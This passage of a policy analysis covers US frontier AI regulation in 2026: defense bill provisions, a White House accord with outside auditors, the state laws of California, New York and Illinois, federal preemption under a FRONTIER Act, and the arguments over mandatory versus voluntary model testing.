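The yearly defense bill has dealt mainly with the military's own AI. The 2026 law orders the Defense Department to set up a team to write testing and security standards for the models the department develops or buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. For 2027, a House Armed Services subcommittee text would add a program for reporting AI incidents in the Defense Department and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.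 Neither title suggests a power over commercial releases.

Some senators also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the 2027 bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Such an exemption could matter for safety because competitors that agree to delay their products, even for good reasons, may be breaking antitrust law.

### The White House accord

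While these bills were pending, the White House chose self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the layers include outside evaluators and supervision by independent directors.

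Banks use similar layers. Internal teams run the controls, an outside auditor checks whether they work, and independent directors hear about problems from someone other than the managers responsible. The directors matter most when a fix would delay a profitable product, because an auditor can report a problem but usually can't make the company fix it.

The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what the companies have to meet.

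Trump called the accord "morally binding", so no court can enforce it. A company could openly fire its auditor without breaking any law, though it might face a fraud claim if it falsely told investors it had one. David Sacks, the former AI czar, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The text mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stronger rules.

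The accord has one real advantage over the bills. It could put auditors inside the main companies about three months after the signing, while the FRONTIER Act would take much longer. Congress could build on the accord by making the audits compulsory and requiring companies to publish the results, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

### State laws and preemption

New York, California and Illinois already have laws that go further than the accord. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes all three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois audit requirement.

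| State law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

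New York applies its main duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws make companies explain and report what they do, but these duties don't include getting a license to release a model.

*Preemption* is the power of federal law to override state law. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. These are the core of the state laws. States could still protect children, enforce general consumer and criminal law, and set rules for the AI they buy. California's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force too, because they fall outside the three areas.

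The word "new" could cause years of litigation. If it means obligations created after the Act, California could keep enforcing its law, but a fourth state couldn't copy that law. If it means any obligation beyond the federal requirements, parts of all three existing state laws might be preempted. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming the laws it wants to replace.

For now, the public would lose little from replacing these laws, because the federal duties are similar and sometimes stricter. California developers would have to report an incident within 3 days instead of 15. State attorneys general could receive the federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the rules. But states could no longer respond to a danger that Congress had missed or was too divided to address, and the FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date. An earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence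 Act of 2026*, would have limited preemption to three years and created a voluntary federal testing program, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). The best reply, and a good argument for a single federal standard, is that a developer releases the same model in every state, so fifty sets of audits would take up experts' time without making it much safer. But three similar state laws are not yet much of a burden. A time limit like the draft's would be a reasonable compromise, since Congress would have to show that the federal system worked before extending it.

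Trump has tried to override state AI laws without waiting for a frontier AI bill. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and White House advisers to draft preemption legislation. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress had already left preemption out of the 2026 defense bill despite Trump's support, and the Senate had blocked an earlier attempt in July 2025, MeriTalk reported.

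### Mandatory or voluntary?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed stricter rules than any of the three bills. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and allow evaluators to work inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training before a model is finished. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

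That waiting period addresses a danger that release rules miss, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research without selling it to anyone. The wait could also slow development. If a developer finished a much stronger model every 180 days and made no progress while it waited, a 90-day wait would stretch each cycle to 270 days. The real delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model. Officials would also need to define "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps.

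The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. Any restriction would require public disclosure and allow court review, whichever law officials relied on. These requirements would also cover export orders, closing the loophole in the FRONTIER Act. The center also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. This would have limited use, because Congress normally needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to overturn an executive decision. Letting each order expire unless Congress extended it would be more effective.

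The American Enterprise Institute and the James Madison Institute, two free-market think tanks, favor voluntary testing. The best argument for voluntary testing is that tests quickly become outdated. A statute requiring today's benchmarks would soon waste testers' time, while CAISI can change its methods freely. Companies may also share more with testers who can't punish them. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations without compulsory powers.

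But a voluntary system works worst when a developer knows or suspects that its model is dangerous and doesn't want anyone to find out. Congress can require testing without writing the test questions into law, as the Risk Evaluation Act would do. Keeping information from routine tests out of penalty cases, except when a company lies or ignores an imminent danger, would preserve much of the openness of voluntary testing. The current system is also a poor example of voluntary testing, because developers know that refusing may lead to an export order.

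#### Delay

Mandatory tests could delay a developer's release long enough for it to lose its lead. Starting the tests on an unfinished version of the model would save time. A fixed deadline would prevent open-ended delays, but the testing agency would need enough money to meet it. Congress could charge developers for the tests. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees, though only to cover the cost of registering them.

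#### Favoritism

A law that let officials block models would also let them punish a company they disliked. The FRONTIER Act leaves the final decision to the Secretary of Commerce, even if the department's head of AI security disagrees. But it also provides for written findings, notice to Congress and court review, which would make abuse easier to detect. Officials already have much of this power through export law and informal requests, usually without having to explain their decisions. A narrow statute would reduce the opportunities for favoritism, as long as it also limited those other routes.

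#### Incumbents and regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry shapes its regulation for its own benefit. Sacks used the term for Amodei's plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had backed Amodei's call in September for a slower pace. These rivals' support could mean they share a real worry, or that they all want to keep new competitors out.

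The FRONTIER Act's spending threshold largely keeps compliance costs from hurting small companies most, which is the usual concern. A $5 million annual audit would be at most 1.5 percent of the average yearly AI spending of any company that needed one. A power to block training is more worrying, because officials could stop a rival from catching up while a leading company kept selling the strong model it already had. The law should therefore apply the same safety tests to models already on sale.

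Capture is a risk in a voluntary system too. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic edited the government's secret testing framework, while the administration largely left smaller developers out. A start-up can at least comment on public rules and challenge them in court. Congress could reduce the risk further by barring officials from joining companies they regulated until a few years after leaving government, and by funding testers who don't depend on the largest developers for work.
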